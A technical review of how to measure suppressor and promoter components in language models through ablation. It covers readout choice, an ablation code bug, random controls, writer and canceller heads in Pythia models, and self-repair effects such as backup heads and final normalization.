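When the model is nearly certain of the right answer, removing a suppressor can barely raise that answer's probability, $p$. Suppose a component lowers the log-odds of the right answer, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 1. Removing it raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 99% only to 99.6%.

A probability near zero can't fall much further. Zhang and Nanda ran into this limit when they looked for Negative Name Mover Heads 10.7 and 11.10. After they swapped one name, the corrupted run gave the original correct name an average probability of 0.03, so inserting a suppressor's output could lower it by at most 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which put the threshold at −0.027. They detected head 10.7 but missed head 11.10, which scored −0.022.

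When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the right name started with a probability of 0.0005, and measuring probability missed both heads. When they corrupted the input with noise instead, the right name started at 0.13, and probability detected both. The logit difference detected both heads in each case. Probability therefore misses suppressors when its starting value leaves no room for their effect. In an ordinary ablation, the right answer usually starts with a high probability, so removing a suppressor has little room to raise it.

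Log-probability helps when the right word's probability is near zero, but unlike a logit difference, it can't rise above 0. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) tested GPT-2 small on repeating a list of four words. The right word's log-probability averaged −0.83, so removing a component could raise it by at most 0.83 on average.

KL divergence measures how much removing a suppressor changes the predictions, but not whether the right answer becomes more or less likely. If two answers each have a probability of 50%, raising the first answer's log-odds by 1 gives a divergence of 0.12, and so does lowering them by 1. Zhang and Nanda's KL scores can be positive or negative because each is the difference between two divergences. A positive score means that the inserted output brought the predictions closer to those on the normal prompt, which isn't quite the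 same as supporting the right answer.

Accuracy changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. On Huang's copying task, GPT-2 small was right 99.5% of the time, so removing a suppressor could improve accuracy by at most half a percentage point. Accuracy and the mean readout can even move in opposite directions. Suppose the readout is +4 on half the prompts and +0.5 on the other half, and removing a component changes these to +6 and −0.5. The mean rises from 2.25 to 2.75, so the component counts as a suppressor, but accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. In Wang's experiments, by contrast, removing the cancellers raised accuracy in all six settings.

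Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, but warn that it can improve when an intervention breaks the model. Indiscriminate damage tends to make predictions more even. If the model already preferred the wrong answer, this raises the right-minus-wrong difference, so any disruptive ablation can look like the removal of a suppressor. Checking the right and wrong answers separately helps, as does splitting the prompts by whether the model originally got them right.

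When a question has several wrong answers, *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares against the average over all the options, much as Lieberum and colleagues did, so that the measurement still captures components that help by lowering the scores of wrong answers.

### A suppressor that looks negligible

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their system groups neurons that respond to similar inputs and affect similar answers, then labels each cluster automatically. They set one cluster at a time to zero and recorded the new probabilities. The log-odds here follow from those probabilities:

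| Cluster removed | Probability of "Austin" | Log-odds | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 96.5% | 3.32 | |
| "not[southern capitals]" | 98.4% | 4.12 | +0.80 |
| "Dallas Texas" | 52.7% | 0.11 | −3.21 |

The second removal has 23 times the effect of the first in percentage points (43.8 against 1.9), but only four times the effect in log-odds. Removing the inhibitory cluster more than doubles the odds of "Austin", from about 28 to 1 to about 62 to 1.

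Small rounding errors matter this close to 100%. The reported probabilities there come in steps of about 0.4 points, so the shift of 0.80 could be anywhere from about 0.65 to 1.0.

Log-odds compare "Austin" with all other tokens together, so the result can differ from a comparison with a single token. "Texas" is normally the runner-up, at about 1.6%, judging by the clusters whose removal has almost no effect. Removing the inhibitory cluster lowers it to 1.2%, so the log-probability lead of "Austin" over "Texas" grows by only about 0.3 nats (the unit of natural logarithms). The rest of the gain in log-odds comes from other tokens, such as "The", which drops from about 0.7% to below 0.05%, and "Oklahoma", which drops from about 0.6% to 0.1%. The cluster is a suppressor by both measures, but it looks more than twice as strong in log-odds as in the comparison with "Texas".

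The choice of rival also affects how large the promoter's effect appears. Removing the "Dallas Texas" cluster shrinks the lead of "Austin" over "Texas" by about 1.4 nats. But "Oklahoma" then becomes the runner-up at 22.1%, and the lead over the strongest rival shrinks by about 3.2 nats.

The inhibitory cluster's role also changes between questions. On a question whose answer was Atlanta, removing the cluster left "Atlanta" at 26.6%, compared with about 34% after several removals that seem to have had no effect. The cluster therefore seems to have slightly supported "Atlanta", despite its label.

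### Why the raw logit is unsafe

Removing components can move every logit at once, because it usually shrinks the residual stream and the final normalization then divides by a smaller number. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 12 and its strongest rival has 10. If the normalization scale shrinks by 5% and nothing else changes, the logits become 12.6 and 10.5. The right answer's raw logit rises by 0.6, as if we had removed a suppressor, but its margin over the rival grows by only 0.1.

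Oskin therefore measures damage by the margin over the strongest rival. A shift common to all logits cancels out of the margin, just as it has no effect on probabilities. A change of scale still stretches or shrinks the margin, but it can't change which token leads. (It is also one source of self-repair, in which the rest of the network offsets part of an ablation.)

To see how much the choice matters, Oskin removed increasing numbers of high-scoring components and counted how often the raw logit and the margin moved in opposite directions:

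| Model | Typical logit of the predicted token | Disagreement at the median removal size | Disagreement at the worst size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's GPT-2-style model | 12.3 | 3% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 23.6 | 5% | 17% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 5.3 | 30% | 40% |
| GPT-2 | −77.8 | 39% | 45% |

In GPT-2, removing promoters tended to raise the predicted token's raw logit, so a researcher relying on raw logits would have labelled those promoters suppressors. Rescaling alone can't explain the rise, because dividing a negative logit by a smaller number makes it more negative. The removed components probably also contributed to an offset shared by the whole vocabulary.

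An ablation can change which token is the strongest rival, as it did above when "Oklahoma" replaced "Texas". When the task supplies a rival, as IOI does, using that one throughout is simpler. Otherwise, it's worth reporting which token was the rival before and after the ablation.

### Removing the right numbers

Code that claims to remove a head may remove something else. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers, $z_h$. The layer multiplies these by an output matrix and adds up the results:

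$$\text{attention output} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} z_h W_O^{(h)}.$$

Setting a head's $z_h$ to zero before the multiplication removes that head. An easy mistake is to zero 64 of the 768 numbers in the layer's final output instead. This doesn't isolate a head, because each of those numbers mixes all 12 heads. In layer 10, it would delete the same 64 positions from the outputs of Name Mover 10.0 and suppressor 10.7, and leave most of both in place.

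Huang found this mistake in an existing codebase and measured how it changed results on the copying task. Across GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the effects from the faulty and correct versions had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads shared none. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001.

The faulty version still produces plausible-looking numbers, so the problem may not be visible in the results. Huang's code includes tests for it, which confirm that the ablation zeroes the chosen head's 64 numbers, that the other inputs to the output matrix stay unchanged, and that the original output returns when the ablation is switched off.

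### Held-out prompts and matched controls

Correct code will also produce some positive shifts by chance. If none of the 144 heads had any effect, and each measured shift had an independent standard error of 0.05, the largest shift would still be about +0.13. Selecting the most extreme heads and reporting their effects on the same prompts would present this noise as a real effect.

To avoid this, Huang chose heads on 100 prompts and measured them on another 100. Each head's score was the drop in the correct word's log-probability when that head was missing, so promoters have positive scores. An ablation shift has the opposite sign. Huang compared the five highest-scoring heads with 1,000 random sets of five, and with 1,000 sets that excluded those five but had the same number of heads in each layer.

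| Heads | Average fall in log-probability (nats) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Five chosen heads | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 (95% confidence interval) |
| Random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 (middle 90% of sets) |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 (middle 90% of sets) |

None of the random sets matched the chosen heads. The layer-matched control is useful because four of the five chosen heads were in the first two layers, where removing a head can disturb every later layer. Each figure averages the effects of removing heads one at a time, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of removing all five together.

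Huang looked only for promoters. To find suppressors, one would choose the heads with the most negative scores and compare them with the lower end of the random range. About one random set in twenty had an average score of −0.033 or lower, so a proposed set of suppressors would have to average clearly below that.

Random controls can considerably change how a result is interpreted. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, removing five random heads lowered GSM8K performance by about 6%, compared with about 40% for the chosen heads. The contrast was much weaker in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, where mean-ablating the chosen units lowered performance by 7.88% and mean-ablating random units lowered it by 5.82%, so most of the loss wasn't specific to the chosen units.

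A second task tests whether an effect is specific to the behaviour being studied. Huang's five heads lowered log-probability by 0.139 nats more on copying than on arithmetic, but 7.8% of random sets would show a difference at least that large. In a larger run with 500 examples, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and the share rose to 27.4%. The heads clearly affect copying, but they may affect much else too. The same comparison would help distinguish a head that opposes one kind of answer from one that makes the model less confident about everything.

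### Checklist

- Choose a readout that compares the right answer with a named rival, and report log-odds or logit differences alongside any probabilities.
- Include prompts with different right answers, and state which prompts supplied the replacement values.
- Try at least two replacement values. If the sign of the shift changes, report both results and don't call the component a suppressor yet.
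- Look at the right and wrong answers separately, and split the prompts by whether the model originally got them right.
- Check that the code changes only the intended component, and that it intervenes on heads before the output matrix.
- Choose candidates on one set of prompts and measure them on another.
- Compare the candidates with random components from the same layers, then repeat the test on a different task.

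## Removing promoters and suppressors separately and together

Removing promoters and suppressors together shows only their net effect, so measuring the effect of each group takes three ablations on the same prompts, one removing the promoters, one removing the suppressors, and one removing both. Wang ran all three on attention heads in Pythia models.

The heads come from research on function vectors. Todd, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* that when a prompt demonstrates a task with a few examples, the model's hidden states contain a compact representation of the task, which researchers can extract as a vector and use to trigger the task. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the heads that produce these vectors, called function-vector heads, with induction heads in 12 models. Learning from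 a few examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. Researchers usually select these heads by the size of their effect, and Wang wanted to know whether heads selected this way all support the answer.

### Two tasks with hidden rules

Each of Wang's prompts gives four examples, each made up of two digits from 0 to 7 and a label, A or B. A fifth pair of digits follows without a label, and the model has to supply it. For example:

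3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,

Here the label is A when the digits add up to more than 7, so the right answer is A. This prompt belongs to the "hierarchical" task, whose other rules are that the first digit is above 3, that the second digit is above 3, or that the two digits are equal. In the "modular" task, the label depends on whether the sum is a multiple of a hidden number (2, 3, 5 or 7).

The four examples above also fit the rule "second digit above 3", which would make the answer B. Such conflicts limit accuracy, but a perfect reasoner would still get more than 90% of hierarchical prompts right if the digits were random and the rules equally likely.

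Wang ran both tasks on three Pythia models, with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of six settings. The readout is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

### Choosing the heads and assigning roles

Wang first screened heads on 192 prompts, giving each a signed DLA score measured relative to the head's average output. Wang then subtracted the head's score with shuffled example labels, to remove any contribution that didn't depend on the labels. The heads with statistically significant scores and those with the largest absolute scores formed a shortlist of 12 to 23 heads per setting.

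The second step used path patching on 200 pairs of prompts. The prompts in a pair ended with the same two digits but followed different rules. For each head $h$, Wang measured the direct effect as a share of the change that the different rule produced:

$$d_h = \frac{\text{average change in the readout through } h\text{'s direct path}}{\text{average absolute change in the readout between the two prompts}}.$$

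Wang called heads with $d_h \ge 0.05$ "writers" (promoters in this report) and heads with $d_h \le -0.05$ "cancellers" (suppressors), and dropped the heads in between. This left 54 writers and 27 cancellers across the six settings, counting a head once for each setting in which it qualified.

Wang then fixed the groups and removed them on 500 new prompts. The promoter and suppressor labels were based on direct effects, but the removals measured total effects, which can have the opposite sign, so the results could have contradicted the labels.

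### Each group alone, then both

The table below shows how much the readout changed, in nats, when zeros replaced the removed heads' outputs. The last column isn't in Wang's table, but follows from the three before it.

| Task and model | Writers / cancellers | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | 8 / 6 | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
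| Hierarchical, 1B | 9 / 4 | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | −0.03 |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | 10 / 4 | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | +0.04 |
| Modular, 410M | 8 / 3 | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | +0.09 |
| Modular, 1B | 8 / 6 | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 0.00 |
| Modular, 1.4B | 11 / 4 | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | −0.02 |

In the first row, removing the eight writers cuts the typical odds of the right label by about a fifth, and removing the six cancellers raises them by about a third. Removing all 14 heads does not change the average readout. This is a real case of the false null result in the six-component example.

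The joint ablation is also misleading in the other settings, though less so. On the modular task at 410M, it lowers the readout by 0.14, little more than a third of the drop from removing the writers alone.

Wang also tested whether randomly relabelling the same heads would separate the effects as well as the real labels did. In five of the six settings, the real labels separated them better than at least 95% of 10,000 random relabellings. In the sixth, the modular task at 1.4B, about 10% of relabellings did as well or better.

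Wang also ran a less informative control, repeating the removals with the heads outside the two groups that were closest in DLA rank. Removing these heads had roughly a fifth of the effect, but their average DLA was also about a fifth as large (0.04 nats against 0.20), so this mostly confirms that heads with higher DLA have larger effects.

### Measuring the interaction

Let $\Delta_P$ be the shift from removing the promoters, $\Delta_S$ the shift from removing the suppressors, and $\Delta_{PS}$ the shift from removing both. The interaction is

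$$I = \Delta_{PS} - \Delta_P - \Delta_S.$$

If the effects simply add up, $I$ is zero. Rearranging gives a more intuitive reading:

$$\Delta_{PS} - \Delta_P = \Delta_S + I.$$

The left side is the effect of removing the suppressors after the promoters have been removed. A negative interaction therefore means that removing the suppressors helps less when the promoters are gone. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) applies the same comparison of observed and additive effects to groups of IOI heads.

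For the hierarchical task at 410M, zero ablation gives $I = 0.00 + 0.25 - 0.29 = -0.04$, so the near-zero joint effect is almost entirely the sum of the separate effects. All six interactions in the table are within 0.09 nats of zero.

Wang also reports that the joint shift was at least 34% smaller than the combined sizes of the two separate shifts. This is weak evidence of how the groups work together, because the sum of two numbers with opposite signs is always smaller in size than their two sizes added together. Wang found the same pattern in 77% of the control groups and treats it as descriptive.

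Replacing the heads' outputs with their task averages gives a different picture:

| Task and model | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.34 | +0.29 | −0.17 | −0.12 |
| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.44 | +0.28 | −0.34 | −0.18 |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.37 | +0.22 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Modular, 410M | −0.31 | +0.13 | −0.23 | −0.05 |
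| Modular, 1B | −0.40 | +0.26 | −0.25 | −0.11 |
| Modular, 1.4B | −0.35 | +0.09 | −0.26 | 0.00 |

The signs of the separate shifts are the same as before, but the joint shift in the first row is now −0.17 instead of 0.00. About half of that difference comes from the larger effect of removing the writers, and half from the interaction. When Wang assigned the roles again on other splits of the prompts, the joint shift in this setting was between −0.05 and −0.07. The exact cancellation in the first table therefore depends on the replacement value and the prompts, although the opposing effects of the two groups are much more stable.

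Mean ablation also gives no positive interactions. In the 1B model on the hierarchical task, removing the cancellers raises the readout by 0.28 when the writers are present but by only 0.10 when the writers are absent. One possible reason is that some writers come after the last cancellers. In the two 24-layer models, the last cancellers are in layer 19, while some writers are in layers 21 to 23. Removing the cancellers could raise the readout partly by changing the input to these later writers, and that part of the increase would disappear if the writers were also removed.

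### Near-zero joint effects in other models

Wang ran a lighter version of the experiment in nine more settings, using mean ablation and 150 to 200 prompts. These covered Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, two Qwen2.5 models and GPT-2 medium. Removing writers lowered the readout and removing cancellers raised it in all nine, although in two settings one of the confidence intervals included zero.

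The joint shift was within 0.03 nats of zero in seven of the nine settings, so an ablation of the combined group would often have found nothing. Three of them show that the reason can differ:

| Model and task | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B, hierarchical | −0.30 | +0.28 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| GPT-2 medium, modular | −0.33 | +0.38 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
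| Qwen2.5 1.5B, modular | −0.44 | +0.11 | −0.03 | +0.30 |

In Pythia 2.8B and GPT-2 medium, the writers and cancellers are about equally strong, and their effects add up to almost nothing. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the writers are four times as strong as the cancellers, and adding their separate effects predicts a joint shift of −0.33, but the measured shift is −0.03 because of a large positive interaction. Opposing signs explain only a quarter of the masking in that model. Determining this requires ablating each group separately as well as together.

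### What happened to accuracy

Removing the cancellers raised accuracy in all six main settings, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, or 12 to 34 more correct answers out of 500. Only the largest gain, on the hierarchical task at 410M, had a confidence interval that excluded zero. The intervals are about as wide as those for two independent samples of 500. Since the prompts were the same before and after the removal, a paired comparison would probably give narrower intervals. It is encouraging that accuracy rose in every setting, but the readout is stronger evidence.

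Before any heads were removed, the models' accuracy on these tasks was only 55% to 61%, where guessing would give 50%. This makes accuracy a poor guide to what the heads do, because small changes in the readout can flip many answers in either direction. On the modular task at 410M, removing both groups raised accuracy by 8 points but lowered the average readout by 0.14. At 1.4B, removing the writers lowered the readout by 0.49 nats but accuracy by only about one point.

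Low accuracy also makes the label "canceller" harder to interpret. A head might count as a canceller because it supports the answer to a different rule, such as "second digit above 3" in the prompt above, rather than because it has a general function of opposing the right one. The ablations can't rule this out, and a model with high accuracy on the tasks would give a clearer test.

### What ranking by size finds

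Wang next ranked all heads by the absolute size of their individual mean-ablation effects and took the top 20 in each of the six settings. The table combines the three models and shows how many of the writers and cancellers appeared in these lists.

| Task | Writers found | Cancellers found |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 1 of 27 | 9 of 14 |
| Modular | 16 of 27 | 1 of 13 |

A researcher using this ranking would find mostly cancellers on one task and mostly writers on the other, but could not tell the difference from the ranking alone.

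It isn't clear why the two tasks differ so much. Dividing each group's mean-ablation shift by its number of heads gives about 0.06 nats per canceller and 0.04 per writer on the hierarchical task, and about 0.04 for both on the modular task. These differences seem too small to account for the reversal, though a few heads could be much stronger than their group's average.

Besides dropping the sign, the ranking also used total effects, whereas the writers and cancellers had to have a direct effect. Heads in neither group filled 50 of the 60 places on the hierarchical lists and 43 of the 60 on the modular lists, and dropping the sign can't explain why they appear. Ranking heads by signed total effect would separate the influence of dropping the sign from that of using total effects. Wang also notes that the ranking isn't the exact procedure Todd and colleagues used to select heads, so the percentages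 don't carry over directly to published lists of function-vector heads.

The shortlist for the signed groups was based on DLA, and partly on its absolute size, so it would probably have missed any head that acts only through later components. The two groups are a selection of heads with direct effects, and the models may contain other promoters and suppressors for these tasks.

### What the cancellers respond to

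A head could lower the right answer's score because of what it reads, or because it adds nearly the same vector regardless of what the examples contain. To distinguish these, Wang took the strongest canceller in each setting, kept its attention weights fixed, and shuffled the value vectors, which carry the content it reads, among the prompt positions. If content didn't matter, the head's negative DLA should have remained.

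Shuffling removed 52% to 83% of the cancellers' effect. For L11.H4 in Pythia-410M, the strongest canceller on both tasks, DLA went from −0.216 to −0.040 on the hierarchical task and from −0.215 to −0.103 on the modular task. Nearly all of this head's opposition came from the positions of the example labels. These cancellers therefore depend on what content they read at each position, although almost half of L11.H4's effect on the modular task remained after shuffling.

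Writers put 34% to 52% of their attention on the example labels. Cancellers put 9 to 17 percentage points less there and attend more to a fixed part of the prompt's format. Attention is an imperfect guide to a head's contribution, however, since 20 of the 27 cancellers still got most of their negative DLA from the content of the examples. The other seven got it mainly from the start of the text or from formatting, and each contributed less than 0.10 nats.

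Wang argues that the cancellers don't perform copy suppression because no single output direction dominates what they write: the largest share for any one direction was 7.5%, below the 50% threshold. But this test doesn't rule out copy suppression as McDougall and colleagues describe it. A head that lowers the logit of whichever token it attends to, across most of the vocabulary, needs many output directions, since a single direction would push the same tokens up or down every time. L11.H4's reliance on the labels would also fit copy suppression, but Wang did not test the head on copying tasks.

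### The same heads on other tasks

Wang tested whether the roles carry over between the two rule tasks by removing the groups found on one task while the model did the other. Removing the writers still lowered the readout and removing the cancellers still raised it, at all three model sizes and whichever task the groups came from. At 410M, removing the six cancellers found on the hierarchical task raised the modular readout by 0.33 nats, twice as much as removing the three found on the modular task.

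The results changed when Wang tested the groups from Pythia-410M on tasks with ordinary words. These tasks used 60 pairs of antonyms and 50 pairs of countries and capitals, again with four examples per prompt. Wang now measured only the correct answer's logit.

| Groups from | Tested on | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | antonyms | −0.48 | −1.56 | −2.00 |
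| Hierarchical | capitals | −0.52 | +0.14 | −0.37 |
| Modular | antonyms | −0.33 | +0.03 | −0.24 |
| Modular | capitals | −0.59 | +0.23 | −0.36 |

Removing the hierarchical cancellers lowered the correct antonym's logit by 1.56 nats, three times as much as removing the writers, so the cancellers were the more important promoters on this task. Some of the drop may come from a fall in all logits, which measuring a single logit can't detect. Still, the same six heads slightly opposed the correct answer on the capitals task, with the same readout and prompt format, so the change of readout alone doesn't explain the reversal.

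Removing L11.H4 alone accounts for only 0.069 of that loss. L11.H4 and L14.H3 are also among the three modular cancellers, and removing those three had no clear effect on antonyms. Most of the 1.56 nats therefore probably comes from the hierarchical cancellers that aren't also modular, or from removing several of the six at once.

In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) give further evidence that a head's role depends on the task. They gave five models the same facts about which points in a small network were connected, and changed only the instruction, which asked either whether a two-step path existed or whether there was a direct connection. They slightly changed the output of one head and measured how later parts of the model responded. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, one head's influence on a later head went from −0.0145 with the first instruction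 to +0.001 with the second, while its influence on another more than doubled.

In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they kept the instruction fixed and edited an early internal state, which changed the fact the model reported. The same later heads then responded to different facts. These experiments control the input more tightly than Wang's comparison between digits and words. But they mostly measure influence on other components, so they don't show a head turning from a promoter of the answer into a suppressor.

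### Why better accuracy doesn't justify deletion

Permanently removing suppressors may improve a model's answers. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) searched three models of about 3 billion parameters for sets of up to three heads whose removal raised accuracy, then tested each set on new examples. Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of model and task. In SmolLM3, arithmetic accuracy rose from 70.4% to 83.5%. The smallest gain was 1.3 points, on a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text.

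They also proved that such heads can arise in a fully trained network. Their simplified model has three attention heads and learns two tasks that disagree about one input, $U$, which is either +1 or −1. Task A requires the model to ignore $U$, and task B requires it to multiply $U$ by a number $a$. If the model multiplies $U$ by $k$ and gets everything else right, its average squared errors are

$$E_A = k^2, \qquad E_B = (a-k)^2.$$

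The average of the two errors is lowest at $k = a/2$, where each task has an error of $a^2/4$. Nguyen and colleagues show that training reaches this compromise and concentrates the response to $U$ in a particular head. Removing that head sets $k$ to zero. The error on task A disappears, but the error on task B quadruples to $a^2$, and the average error doubles.

Someone who tested only task A would see a head that only does harm, even though the trained model was already the best possible compromise. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that this explains the gains in real language models, but Wang's antonym result shows the same pattern. Deleting the six hierarchical cancellers from Pythia-410M improves its performance on the task used to identify them and worsens it on another.

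Wang checked whether the cancellers were specific to the rule tasks. For 19 of the 27, the effect on the rule task was at least five times the effect on predicting random tokens. But random tokens follow no pattern, so this control can't show whether a head helps with ordinary language. For example, head 10.7 in GPT-2 small hurts IOI but slightly improves predictions on web text. To justify deleting suppressors, researchers would need to remove all the chosen heads together and test the model on ordinary text and a range of other tasks.

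Removing many such heads is riskier still. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) scored heads with SHAP, which divides credit for a prediction among the parts that produced it, and then removed increasing numbers of heads. Removing a few could raise accuracy on specific tasks. In a 7-billion-parameter model, performance collapsed after about 200 removals on one task and 400 on another, and these thresholds were similar whether the removed heads had positive or negative scores.

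## Separating suppression from compensation by the rest of the network

When Wang removed writers and cancellers together from Qwen2.5 1.5B, their opposite signs explained only a quarter of the masking, and an interaction between the two groups explained the rest. A small ablation effect can therefore arise because the removed set contained promoters and suppressors that offset each other, or because the remaining components compensated for part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair.

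### How much of the expected loss goes missing

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the change in the readout minus the change in the removed component's own direct contribution:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta R - \Delta D.$$

Suppose a head contributes +0.5 and its replacement contributes nothing, so $\Delta D = -0.5$. If the readout falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. The same subtraction works for a set of components, because $\Delta D$ is a signed sum that already includes any cancellation between promoters and suppressors in the set. When the removed component is a suppressor, $\Delta D$ is positive and compensation makes the self-repair negative.

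Oskin made this comparison in the GPT-2-style model by removing the components with the most positive contributions to the predicted token's logit and comparing the logit's fall with the sum of those contributions. The logit fell by 42% of that sum when four components were removed, 50% for 16 and 47% for 64. Suppressors inside the removed sets can't explain the shortfall, because the sets came from the top of a signed ranking. Oskin attributes it to the remaining components, whose outputs change after the removal. But these are raw logits, so the figures don't separate the remaining components' effect from that of normalization.

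McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) published the best-known study of compensation, *The Hydra Effect*. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model 1,209 factual prompts, replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, and measured every later layer's direct effect before and after. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the predicted token. Late MLP layers that had been lowering the token's logit also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

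The comparison to the Hydra only partly fits. Compensation tracked the ablated layer's direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. At that layer, almost all the compensation came from MLP layers suppressing the token less, and hardly any came from attention layers taking over.

An average of this kind is a poor guide to a single prompt. Rushing and Nanda ablated heads one at a time in several models on ordinary text and found compensation for many late heads, but its size varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the correct token's logit rose after the ablation.

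### A suppressor with less to suppress

Suppose a promoter contributes +3 to the readout and a later suppressor that responds to it contributes −2. If nothing else affects the readout, it is 1. Removing the promoter takes away 3. With less to suppress, the suppressor's contribution weakens from −2 to −0.5, which adds back 1.5. The readout ends at −0.5, so it falls by 1.5 instead of 3.

The promoter writes 3 logits here, but this causes 1.5 logits of extra suppression, so the final readout rises by only 1.5 logits. The difference comes from suppression, not from another component replacing the promoter's contribution. The correct figure depends on whether we are measuring how much the promoter writes (3 logits) or how much the readout depends on it (1.5 logits).

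McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with two extreme cases in which ablating a component has no effect. In the first, a later component always cancels whatever the earlier one writes, so the earlier component never influences the model's output. In the second, the later component writes nothing while the earlier one is intact, but supplies the same output when the earlier one is ablated. The earlier component gets an ablation score of zero in both cases, even though in the second it alone supplies that output in the intact model.

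McDougall and colleagues measured the contribution of suppressors to self-repair on IOI. They ablated the Name Mover Heads and recorded each later head's contribution to the logit difference before ($x_c$) and after ($y_c$). A head's share of the self-repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)},$$

where the sum runs over the later components. The two Negative Name Movers, 10.7 and 11.10, together accounted for 39%. This fits copy suppression, since removing the Name Movers removes much of the prediction that these heads act against. The match is imperfect, however. When the researchers passed on only the part of the change that lay along the right name's unembedding vector, they reproduced only part of the heads' response, so something else in the Name Movers' output matters too.

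Suppressors can also compensate for each other. If head 10.7 is ablated, the name's logit is still high at layer 11, so head 11.10 has more to suppress. McDougall and colleagues found that the route through 11.10 accounts for up to half of 10.7's indirect effect on the loss. Ablating suppressors one at a time can therefore underestimate their effects, just as it does for promoters.

### Backup heads

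Most of the remaining self-repair on IOI comes from heads that add support for the correct name. Wang and colleagues identified eight Backup Name Movers in GPT-2 small, which contribute little to the correct name while the main Name Movers are intact and more when those are ablated.

Backup heads and suppressors both raise the readout after the ablation, but through opposite changes in attention. McDougall and colleagues traced the connections in the weights:

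| Head | Attention to a name while the Name Movers predict it | Effect of attending to the name |
|---|---|---|
| Negative Name Mover | more | lowers its logit |
| Backup Name Mover | less | raises its logit |

Ablating the Name Movers makes the negative heads attend to the name less and suppress it less, while the backup heads attend to it more and copy it more. Removing the name's unembedding direction from the Name Movers' output made little difference to most backup heads, so they seem to respond to some other part of that output.

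Wang and colleagues suggested that models might learn backups because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Chinchilla model in the Hydra study also compensates, even though it was trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda offer another explanation, which they call speculative. Many layers may work by improving a running guess, so that several heads can do the same job and the earliest one usually does it. In support, they report that backup heads start copying names if they receive the residual stream that the main Name Movers normally read. On general text, these heads sometimes copy names without any ablation. But the explanation doesn't cover every component, since they note that induction heads, for example, don't seem to have backups.

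### Later MLP layers

Some MLP neurons also suppress the right token less after an ablation, an effect Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. They found it in Pythia-160M by ablating a head just before the last MLP layer and identifying, on each token, the neuron that compensated most for the ablation. This neuron usually contributed negatively to the right token before the ablation and less negatively afterwards, even though the layer as a whole nearly always supported that token.

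A few neurons can account for much of the compensation. In the last layer of Llama-7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons restored at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the most helpful neurons vary from token to token. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens where the layer compensated most. Averaging each neuron's change over a mixed set of prompts would therefore miss most of this effect. Many other neurons also change slightly in both directions, and their changes largely cancel out.

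### The final normalization

Compensation can occur even when no later component changes its output. Removing a component usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalization scales up what remains. This rescaling offsets more of the lost contribution when the readout is already large, as a raw logit often is. If the removed component was a weak promoter, the rescaling can outweigh the loss of its contribution and make it look like a suppressor.

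Rushing and Nanda saw this in a last-layer head of Pythia-160M. In this model, attention and MLP run in parallel, so only the normalization comes after a last-layer head. Zeroing the head's output raised the correct token's logit on some tokens where the head's direct effect was positive.

Zero ablation shrinks the residual stream most reliably. For another head in the same layer, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, the scale shrank in every case when the head's output was replaced with zeros, in 98.75% of cases when it was replaced with its mean, and in 90.66% when it was replaced with values from other text. Across many layers and models, normalization compensated for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this as a rough figure because they had to cap each token's percentage between 0% and 100% to keep extreme values from dominating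 the average.

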